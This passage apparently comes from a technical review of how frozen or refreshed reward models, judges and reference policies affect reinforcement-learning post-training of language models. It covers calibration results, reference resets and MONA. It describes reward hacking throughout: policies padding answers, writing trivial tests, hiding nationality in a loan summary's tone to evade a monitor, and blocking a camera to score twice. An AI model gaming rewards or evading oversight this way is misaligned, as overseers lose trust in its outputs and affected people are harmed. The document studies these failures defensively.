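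They then kept the reward continuous and varied the length correction. The table below gives the correction's strength as its size relative to the usual gap in score between correct and wrong answers. Accuracy is on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Reward | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no correction | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
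| Continuous, strength 16% | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Continuous, strength 34% | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Continuous, strength 56% | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Yes-or-no, mean of three runs | 25.7% | 21.2% | −2% to −7% |
| True labels | 25.0% | 21.7% | About 0% |

The strongest correction gave the highest peak accuracy and the lowest final accuracy. The 29.2% peak comes from a single evaluation, but a similar run that used group-relative advantages also rose to 28.3% and ended at 15.8%. It isn't clear why accuracy rose so far, because the correction changed answer length along with everything else the policy learned.

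At step 1, the policy stated its final answer about twice per response. By step 250, it did so 68 times, and nearly all its responses ran into the length limit. This was the only run in which the network's AUC fell significantly, from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, probably because the network had learned from few responses like these. A developer who compared only the mean raw score with the true accuracy would have missed the problem, since the two stayed within 0.075 of each other throughout.

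A cut-off reduces the incentive to exploit such errors. If padding adds 0.1 to an answer's score, it raises a continuous reward for every answer, but it raises a yes-or-no reward only for answers it lifts over the cut-off. Answers already above it gain nothing. Those just below it still benefit, which may be how the excess reward in the yes-or-no runs grew. With a cut-off of 0.6 and no length correction, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

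### When the developer changes the length limit

The value network had learned from answers of up to 5,120 or 8,192 tokens. Li and colleagues then trained a policy with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and at the start of training only 0.7% of its answers finished within that limit. The share of correct training answers rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but validation accuracy, measured with long answers allowed, fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

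The average score was already about 0.4 too high at the first step, so drift didn't cause the scoring error. A more likely cause is that the network predicted whether an answer would be correct if the model kept writing, which the length limit prevented. Validation accuracy may have fallen partly because this run used the raw score, which favors short answers. The limit itself may also have contributed, since a policy trained on true labels under the same limit might also have lost some of its ability to reason at length.

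Li and colleagues cut long answers down to 1,024 tokens and scored the fragments. Of the fragments that scored above the cut-off, 88% were correct. When the policy wrote under a real 1,024-token limit, only 21% of the answers above the cut-off were correct. Testing only on the shortened answers would have missed this scoring error, so a scorer needs to be tested on answers written under the conditions of the actual run.

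A milder limit of 4,096 tokens did not cause this problem, although it left about half the answers unfinished. After refitting the length correction and cut-off on 512 new answers, Li and colleagues got an average validation accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 46.6% from training on true labels under the same limit.

### Strong and weak judges

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a frozen judge that had never been fitted to the policy it scored. The judge, a language model with about 27 billion parameters, estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems for 100 steps.

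The calibration carried over to the new policy. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, and the pooled AUC over all 25,600 training answers was 0.956. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Answers grew about 25% longer, but they grew just as much when the policy was trained on the answer key, so the extra length isn't evidence of exploitation.

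On 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.89, but overestimated how many were correct. Its average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9 to 10% during training, so the judge doesn't seem to have become less accurate as the policy drifted. The overestimate more likely comes from the higher proportion of wrong answers, as in the first row of the calibration table. The trained policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, a gap small enough to be noise.

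This is good evidence, but it covers a short period and only one seed, and the judge was much larger than the policy. RFPO's best continuous run peaked at step 110, so a test that ended at step 100 would have shown only its success. Steps in the two experiments aren't the same size, but 100 steps may be too few for some kinds of exploitation to appear.

Longer runs with weaker judges went less well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and science answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied but a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

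| Training judge | Rejected, medicine | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The percentages could rise even if the weak judge's error rates stayed the same, because once the policy has made the easy real improvements, a larger share of the new marks will be mistakes. The kinds of mistake also hardly changed during training. The most common was marking a multi-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its parts.

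### A process reward that kept rising

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to edit film trailers. The model chose shots, ordered them, trimmed them, or finished an edit with sound and transitions. A fixed outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn as helpful, neutral or harmful. The trainer added 0.5 times this process reward to a reward for the finished result, which came from exact checks and a different Gemini model.

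The process reward rose throughout the 50 updates, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. By then the model was gathering more and more evidence and often failed to deliver an edit. In the final evaluation, it made three times as many tool calls as a model trained on outcomes alone, and 44.1% of its attempts ran out of budget, compared with 0.3% for the other model.

Zhao and colleagues then restarted from update 20 of the same run and reduced the weight of the process reward. At update $u$, between 20 and 30, the weight was

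$$0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3,$$

which falls to 0.0625 halfway through and to zero at update 30. The remaining updates used only the outcome reward.

| Training | Overall score | Finishing edits | Ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Process reward, reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

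The two process-reward runs shared their first 20 updates, so comparing them isolates the effect of the later weight fairly well. But there was only one run of each kind, and Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. The advantage over outcome-only training came almost entirely from finishing edits, the longest task. On the three shorter tasks, the average scores were 0.568 and 0.559.

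No one checked the judge's scores of individual turns against the truth during training, so it isn't clear that the judge became less accurate. Inspecting another shot may really help each time, but a model that never stops inspecting will not finish. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes web agents that earned rewards by filling in form fields and never submitted the form. Giving step rewards only after a successful submission didn't solve this at the start of training, when every attempt failed and earned nothing.

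The timing of the reduction can also matter. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compared several schedules for reducing a reward for good reasoning in a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. A linear reduction did worst, lowering scores by an average of 2.35 points, and the paper suggests that this schedule removed the extra reward too early.

### What makes a frozen scorer exploitable

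The results from Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge and the video-editing judge are about freezing a scorer in general, because neither judge was an estimate from the initial policy. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards answers that a model is confident in, and in one experiment that model was a frozen copy of the base model, which was the starting policy. Around step 100, the policy learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer. This didn't happen when the current policy measured its own confidence. Neither version used labels, so the difference came from letting the scorer change with the policy.

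A scorer's leftover bias is most dangerous when the policy can easily trigger it. One study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi added errors to a checker for simple reasoning problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy already wrote it. Length was an easy trigger in RFPO because every policy can make its answers longer or shorter.

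A ceiling on the reward helped in RFPO, but it isn't enough if the policy can reach the ceiling with a bad answer. Another study in the survey used a yes-or-no judge, and 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A yes-or-no rule isn't always necessary either, since Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave continuous probabilities and their policy didn't exploit them within 100 steps.

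A scorer with good test results can still fail on outputs unlike those it was fitted on. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that without strict format rules, its policies attached a solved problem to a failed attempt. The reward model gave these answers full marks while accuracy on maths tests dropped to near zero. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy learned to write one correct step and stop. Adding true rewards on 10% of the data didn't reliably delay this, whereas in RFPO, true rewards on half the data reduced excess reward.

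### What regular tests can miss

Exploitation can begin late in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to check 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The reward from one fine-tuned checker stayed close to GPT-4o's for about 450 steps, then diverged, and training eventually collapsed. The checker had done well on a fixed test beforehand. The same model before fine-tuning had done worse on that test but didn't fail in this way.

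A scorer can also fail while its scores barely change. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) trained simulated robots for 500 more steps against a frozen model of their environment. One robot's true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while the model's predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. Audits with samples of two or four detected none of the failures.

When a trusted judge is too expensive to use regularly, the policy's own probabilities may serve as a warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the grading criteria, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the criteria. This difference should shrink as the policy learns what the criteria require. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward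 was still rising.

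## What large training runs report about fresh labels and reset references

Companies that train large models rarely run controlled comparisons like those described so far, because a second full run with frozen labels or a fixed reference would cost too much. They report what they did and how the scores changed, but they choose what to disclose and usually alter several things between versions. Their reports are therefore good evidence that a method is workable, but weaker evidence that it caused an improvement.

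### Fresh labels in production

Regular relabelling dates back to the early chat assistants. In its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic reported that its reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where they had few comparisons to learn from. Anthropic therefore collected comparisons of its latest policies' answers and retrained the reward models and policies roughly weekly. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes a similar process, in which Meta collected new comparisons of the latest model's outputs in successive rounds to keep the reward model accurate on them.

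A more recent account comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, who describe 15 versions of a social chatbot that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each new reward model learned from all the comparisons collected so far. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each one ranked correctly, for replies in finished conversations from late 2024:

| Reward model's last batch | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
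|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

When annotators chatted with the model live, the September reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on later ones, about the same as guessing.

Policy drift probably explains only part of this. If it were the main cause, we would expect the September reward model to do worse on December's pairs than on October's, but it did equally badly on both. The annotators' questions, the product's features and the ways of generating replies to compare also changed over the project. Whatever the cause, a reward model frozen in September would have been little use a month later, and adding new batches fixed it without making it worse on the old ones.

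Fresh labels didn't prevent overoptimisation within a cycle. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65% for earlier successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test on real users, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9% and its breadth hardly changed. The model's use of emojis had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat 65% as the limit, based largely on this one failure. The next three versions did better, but their annotation guidelines and data had also changed.

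The user tests had a control group, and one test compared models from two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The first run used prompts from conversations with the latest model, and the second used prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first run's model had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second's. This supports using fresh prompts, but it doesn't test fresh labels.

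Other developers try to avoid retraining the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, says the developers scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because the policy could exploit a learned reward model in large runs, and retraining that model would take more compute and complicate the pipeline. They trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, but used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The report shows a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

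One advantage of a frozen reward model, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out, is that it gives the policy a stationary objective. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives stable scoring as the reason for grading some professional tasks with a fixed copy of the company's own fine-tuned model. Xiaomi refreshes the tasks instead of this judge. Before training, an agent searches each coding environment for ways to cheat. During training, the developers audit the policy's work, close any new loopholes they find, and set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero.

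Relabelling also does not always help outside the training data. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of self-improving driving policies, refreshing the scorer did not fix its rankings in Boston, which was not one of its training cities.

### Rules for moving the reference policy

A developer who keeps the reward fixed can still update the reference policy in the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* did this every 400 steps, replacing the reference with the latest policy, and used a KL weight of 0.001. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained without supervised fine-tuning, ran for 10,400 steps, so its reference changed about 25 times.

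ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is a 2025 Nvidia recipe for runs that continue long after progress would normally stall. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* summarises its stated reason for resetting the reference policy, which is that the KL from a fixed reference grows until it dominates the objective and suppresses useful updates. In the runs described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a separate Nvidia report, the developers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The KL weight was 0.0001.

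A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained in eight stages, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Later stages also added new data, penalised answers that didn't end properly, doubled the number of answers per prompt and lengthened the context. The second stage is the fairest test of resetting the reference because the setup otherwise stayed the same. Scores recovered in that stage, but the optimiser was also reset, which could have helped, and scores that have just dropped often recover partly by chance. In the smaller OCRM ablation, moving the reference produced most of the gain, while resetting the optimiser and value network produced almost none.

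The stated reason needs some care, because 0.0001 is a very small weight. In the usual implementation, which *DeepSeek-R1* and *Scaling Up RL* share, the penalty adds this amount to the score that pushes each sampled token up or down:

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right).$$

The reward's contribution, the normalised advantage, is typically about 1 in size. If training has made a token more likely than it was under the reference, the penalty pushes against it with a strength of at most $\beta$, or 0.0001, however rare the token was before. If the reference makes a token 1,000 times likelier than the policy does, the penalty pushes in its favour with a strength of about 0.1. So the penalty can dominate only if the policy almost never produces something the reference still does, or if the pushes from the reward mostly cancel out, as they may on a plateau.

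Averaged over fresh samples, the penalty's updates follow the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which reverses the KL direction in the standard objective. Lambert explains that this direction penalises a model for giving low probability to text the reference often produces. The penalty in these recipes is therefore better at preserving old behaviour than at blocking a new exploit.

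### Moving the reference in preference training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, applied the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), and called the result TR-DPO, for "trust region". They tested a hard update, which copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps, and a soft one, which blends their parameters:

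$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The best settings in their 2.8-billion-parameter tests were $\tau=512$ and $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6. If the reference is blended at every step with $\alpha=0.6$, it is on average less than one update old, so it limits how fast the policy changes much more than how far it moves overall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that blends only at set intervals. Meta also trained its chatbot with a moving average of the initial and intermediate checkpoints.

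The argument for TR-DPO is that the DPO loss flattens during training. Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the gap in log-ratio between the preferred and rejected answers. The gradient from that pair is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start but only 0.018 at $m=4$. If the probabilities of good answers have started to fall by then, the loss does little to reverse the decline. Replacing the reference with the current policy sets $m$ back to zero and $\sigma(-m)$ back to 0.5.

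On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, updating the reference during training raised win rates by 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. Answers also scored higher at the same KL from the original model, which suggests that the gains don't come only from letting the model drift further. GPT-4 was the judge, and the quality ratings in the equal-KL comparison came from only 150 prompts.

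A reset also changes the result of training on the same labels. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, DPO with a fixed reference should settle at $m=1$. After a reset, training on the same labels should add another point. Without any new judgments, four completed stages add up to four points, as if people preferred that answer 98% of the time.

### How small steps add up

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the general formula. Each stage, if solved exactly, multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. After $t$ stages,

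$$\pi_t(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(t\,r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. This is the policy that a single run would reach with the penalty weight cut to $\beta/t$.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1 to a bad answer and 0 to everything else. The original reference produces the bad answer once in 1,000 outputs, and $\beta=0.5$. Each stage then multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

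| Stages completed | Equivalent single penalty | Share of bad answers | KL from the stage's own reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 96% | 0.16 | 6.43 |

With a fixed reference, the best policy under this penalty would write the bad answer 0.7% of the time, however long training lasted, but with resets the share reaches 96%. A developer who logs only the KL from the latest reference never sees a figure above 0.45. The logged figures sum to 0.97, while the divergence from the original reference is 6.43, because KL divergences measured from different references don't add up to the total. The developer could detect the drift by keeping the original reference and measuring against it as well.

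If the reward is right, the same multiplication raises a correct answer that starts at 25% probability to 71% after one stage and 95% after two.

In theory, a developer could get the same result by choosing a smaller penalty at the start. Huang and colleagues argue for resets because real training moves toward the best policy by gradient steps. With a weak penalty, a common and fairly good answer can gain probability so fast that a rarer, better one becomes less likely, even as the average reward rises. They construct a problem where the original model finds the best answer in at least about one attempt in six, but basic policy-gradient training with a fixed reference makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers, even with exact gradients and at any strength of KL penalty. If $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall in reward, the number of steps this training needs grows exponentially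 in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. With a strong penalty and resets, the number grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$.

That guarantee assumes that the policy is a simplified one built on fixed features and that each stage is solved accurately enough. It also assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward model is flawed, the "best" answer that resets keep reachable may be one that exploits the model's errors.

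A compromise is to penalise distance from both the latest policy and the original. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) analyses an algorithm of this kind, although the resets in its title are different. Each update can raise the KL from the original model by at most $r_{\max}/\lambda$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the original penalty, so the bound on the total still grows with the number of updates. If $r_{\max}$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the limit is 2 per update, whereas the fourth stage in the table added 3.2.

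### The case for keeping the original reference

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes runs where the reward and the KL from the reference keep rising while held-out scores fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma recommends a KL weight of at least 0.001, ten times ProRL's. Refreshing the reference about every 100 steps is safe only if the algorithm is built for a moving reference. If the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, refreshing it weakens that protection, so Verma prefers to keep the reference fixed and tighten the penalty or stop earlier. The chapter's summary lists refreshing as a fix without this condition. The advice comes from runs on one or a few GPUs, so it may not carry over to the largest runs.

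DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which its correctness reward didn't discourage. Once a policy that mixes languages becomes the reference, the KL penalty no longer discourages mixing either, and may even help preserve it. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a separate reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

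Tightening the KL penalty can also remove most of the benefit of training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty learned to exploit its grader in 49.8% of attempts under the prompt used in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's more selective penalty, which discourages outputs that the initial model's default persona would rarely produce, suppressed the exploit and kept the accuracy gain. The initial model can therefore be a useful reference even when a uniform penalty on all change from it restricts training too much.

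### Training without the KL penalty

When a program can check the answers, the policy doesn't have to stay close to the data a reward model was trained on, and many recipes drop the penalty for moving away from the reference. For stability, they use other controls, such as clipping and leaving out prompts on which every answer gets the same score. Clipping doesn't limit the total drift, and neither does resetting the reference after every step.

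*Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the KL penalty suits base models, but that a model already fine-tuned to reason still benefits from a small one. Xiaomi's later and much larger run, described in *MiMo-V2.6*, began reinforcement learning after a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, yet its stated loss has no KL term. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during a run that cost $2.6 million. This shows that a large run can succeed without the penalty, but not that the penalty would have hurt.

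It is also a harder case than exact checking because some of its rewards came from a frozen judge and others from models that compare answers within a group. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy near outputs that those judges score accurately, so the audits are the main protection against stale or exploitable scores.

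## Fixed evaluations as a guard against multi-step reward hacking

Most fixes for staleness make the evaluation follow the trained policy more closely. That can backfire when the reward is exploitable, because an up-to-date value also credits an early step for a later exploit the policy has just learned.

Suppose an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole. The developers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can then score twice. The time it spends blocking the camera reduces its score by 0.1 points, and the reference policy always stops after one box.

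| First action | Value if the current policy continues | Value if the reference policy continues |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight for the hole | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Block the camera | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The reference policy's value for blocking the camera is one point too low for the current policy, and this error keeps the agent from learning the exploit. But the table would be the same if the detour fetched a tool that let a skilled agent do twice as much honest work. The fixed values discourage any plan that earns its reward only through later steps the reference policy wouldn't take. They kept the policy away from method B in the two-choice problem for the same reason.

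### Fixed scores still allow the exploit if the trainer adds them up

In the camera example, blocking has a reference advantage of −0.1, and then scoring twice instead of once has an advantage of +1. These add up to 0.9, which is the exploit's gain over the direct route, as the performance difference lemma implies. More generally, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same optimal policy as the original reward. This is useful when the reward is sound, but when it is flawed, ordinary training on frozen advantages still favours the exploit, so the trainer also has to stop later scores from counting towards earlier actions.

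Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that does this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training chooses the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise the immediate reward plus everything that follows:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps future prospects:

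$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer already considers promising. Rewarding each step isn't enough to make a method MONA, since many methods with step rewards still maximise their sum.

Fixed evaluations are meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward only because at least two steps work together. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no training incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading the person who gives it.

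The overseer can be a frozen policy, a person, a reward model, a hand-written rule or a research project, as long as its approval doesn't depend on what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step labels made by finishing the solution and checking the answer, as in Math-Shepherd.

The approval in MONA can come from a reference policy's value function, which makes the method easy to analyse. With this approval and perfect optimisation, MONA performs one step of policy improvement on the reference policy. The resulting policy earns at least as much observed reward as the reference policy, but it may miss plans that need a second round of improvement.

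### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, and in a small gridworld. In the language-model tasks, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward counted towards the first step.

The model turned a programming problem into ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. The approval for the first step was a rating from a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which judged whether the tests were valid and correct but was not instructed to consider how much they covered. The second reward was the share of the model's own tests that its code passed, minus a penalty for length.

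After about 500 updates, ordinary training produced a model that wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Across ten random seeds, models trained with MONA earned less observed reward but did better on held-out tests. Because the prompt had told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, the result is weak evidence of how MONA would affect a coding model at full strength.

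**Judging loan applications.** The model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. For the approval part of the reward, a fixed language model gave a penalty whenever the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4.

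MONA scored about 0.4, and swapping the applicant's nationality while leaving everything else the same made no difference. Ordinary training scored well above 0.4, but its score fell sharply after the same swap. The model had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone, which the monitor didn't catch. The extra reward from ordinary training depended on nationality, which the developers didn't want.

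The monitor contributed little to this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, but with ordinary training the model still learned to hide the information in the tone. They think the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

In Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes on a four-by-four grid. The researchers computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box, then used that policy's value function as the approval. The agent behaved as intended when it optimised one step at a time, but it learned to block the camera when it optimised over a longer horizon.

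With random noise added to the approval to imitate a poor overseer, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but it still succeeded without cheating at a range of horizons. In a separate test, MONA started from a policy that always blocked the camera and trained it to stop, so the method doesn't work only by steering exploration away from the exploit.

This experiment can't measure how much capability a model loses under MONA, because the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. A fourth environment, in which two models bid in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

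### A frozen policy can be led into the exploit

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on a frozen policy's continuations in the loan task. The trained model wrote the summary, a frozen model made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval. Reward hacking came back even though the optimisation was still myopic. The trained model wrote summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model towards the answer that matched the applicant's nationality.

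The reference policy in Camera Dropbox would never push in a second box, whatever the agent did beforehand, but the frozen loan model could complete the exploit without detecting it. A developer who relies on a reference policy for protection therefore needs to know how it behaves in situations that the trained policy sets up, as well as on its own.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

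| Source of approval | Multi-step exploits it can still reward |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Those the overseer would carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Those that look like good plans |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Those that the forecaster expects to score well |
| Overseer actually finishes the task | Those that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
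| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
| Agent's real result | All of them, as in ordinary training |

Replacing the reference policy with the trained one moves the approval towards the bottom of this table. In the camera example, a MONA agent that finds the camera already blocked will learn to push in both boxes, because that earns reward immediately. If the developer then makes this agent the reference policy, the value of blocking the camera rises from 0.9 to 1.9, and the next round of training teaches the agent to block it. A hack that needs a longer set-up may take more rounds to learn. Measuring values again under each new policy, as AgentPRM does, keeps them accurate but would bring the incentive back in the same way.

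New human judgments are less risky if people judge the proposed step without seeing how earlier attempts turned out. If they see those results, they may learn that a blocked camera tends to precede a high score and start approving steps that block the camera without knowing why.

### Objections and replies

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step. In the coding task, some models wrote a solution that listed the expected output for every test. The length penalty, not MONA, discouraged this. Most of the frozen scorers in earlier experiments also failed within a single answer, so MONA would not have helped there. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can catch these exploits more easily because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with its evaluation. This depends on choosing steps small enough for overseers to judge.

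In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's developers, Filan (2025) questions how much of the protection comes from myopia. If the rater had scored trivial and thorough tests equally, MONA's training would not have favoured either, and the outcome would have depended on what the model already tended to write. Lindner agrees that the rater probably favoured thorough tests slightly, despite its instructions, and says the team never tested a reward for correctness alone. He replies that a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd, and that a slight preference is enough when the later reward doesn't count.

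A harder case is when the overseer foresees the good result but not how the agent will get it. Filan's example is an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a goal. The overseer can correctly predict that the plan will make a profit and approve it without seeing that the profit will come from something harmful. An overseer with less foresight would see no reason to approve the plan, and one with more would object to it. Lindner considers this middle case less likely than the other two but accepts that a prediction market could produce it. He has no general method for designing approval that avoids it.

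The tests with noisy approval don't rule out multi-step reward hacking, because random errors rarely favour the same exploit repeatedly. A consistent bias towards steps that happen to prepare an exploit would be more dangerous, and Lindner says it is an open question how likely such a bias is.

Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, note that an agent might have goals of its own and choose a step that commits its later selves to them, even though training never rewarded this. A longer horizon doesn't always raise the observed reward either. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one or three steps ahead picks the first path, but an agent that looks two steps ahead picks the second. Farquhar and colleagues therefore couldn't prove a general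 trade-off between horizon and safety without strong assumptions about the task.

### What the protection costs

MONA is likely to miss good plans that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring plan that no one understands could be a good new strategy or could just exploit an error in the reward.

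Filan thinks the loss may be smaller than this suggests, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves, so an agent could become better than its overseer by proposing ideas for approval. Filan suggests measuring this by training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur's value function and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. This would test the loss much better than Camera Dropbox does, because the amateur has plenty of room for improvement.

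In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. They recommended it when even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them.

### Learned approval

A developer would usually have to learn the approval from limited data. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other the exploit, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

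| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval, original data | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% |

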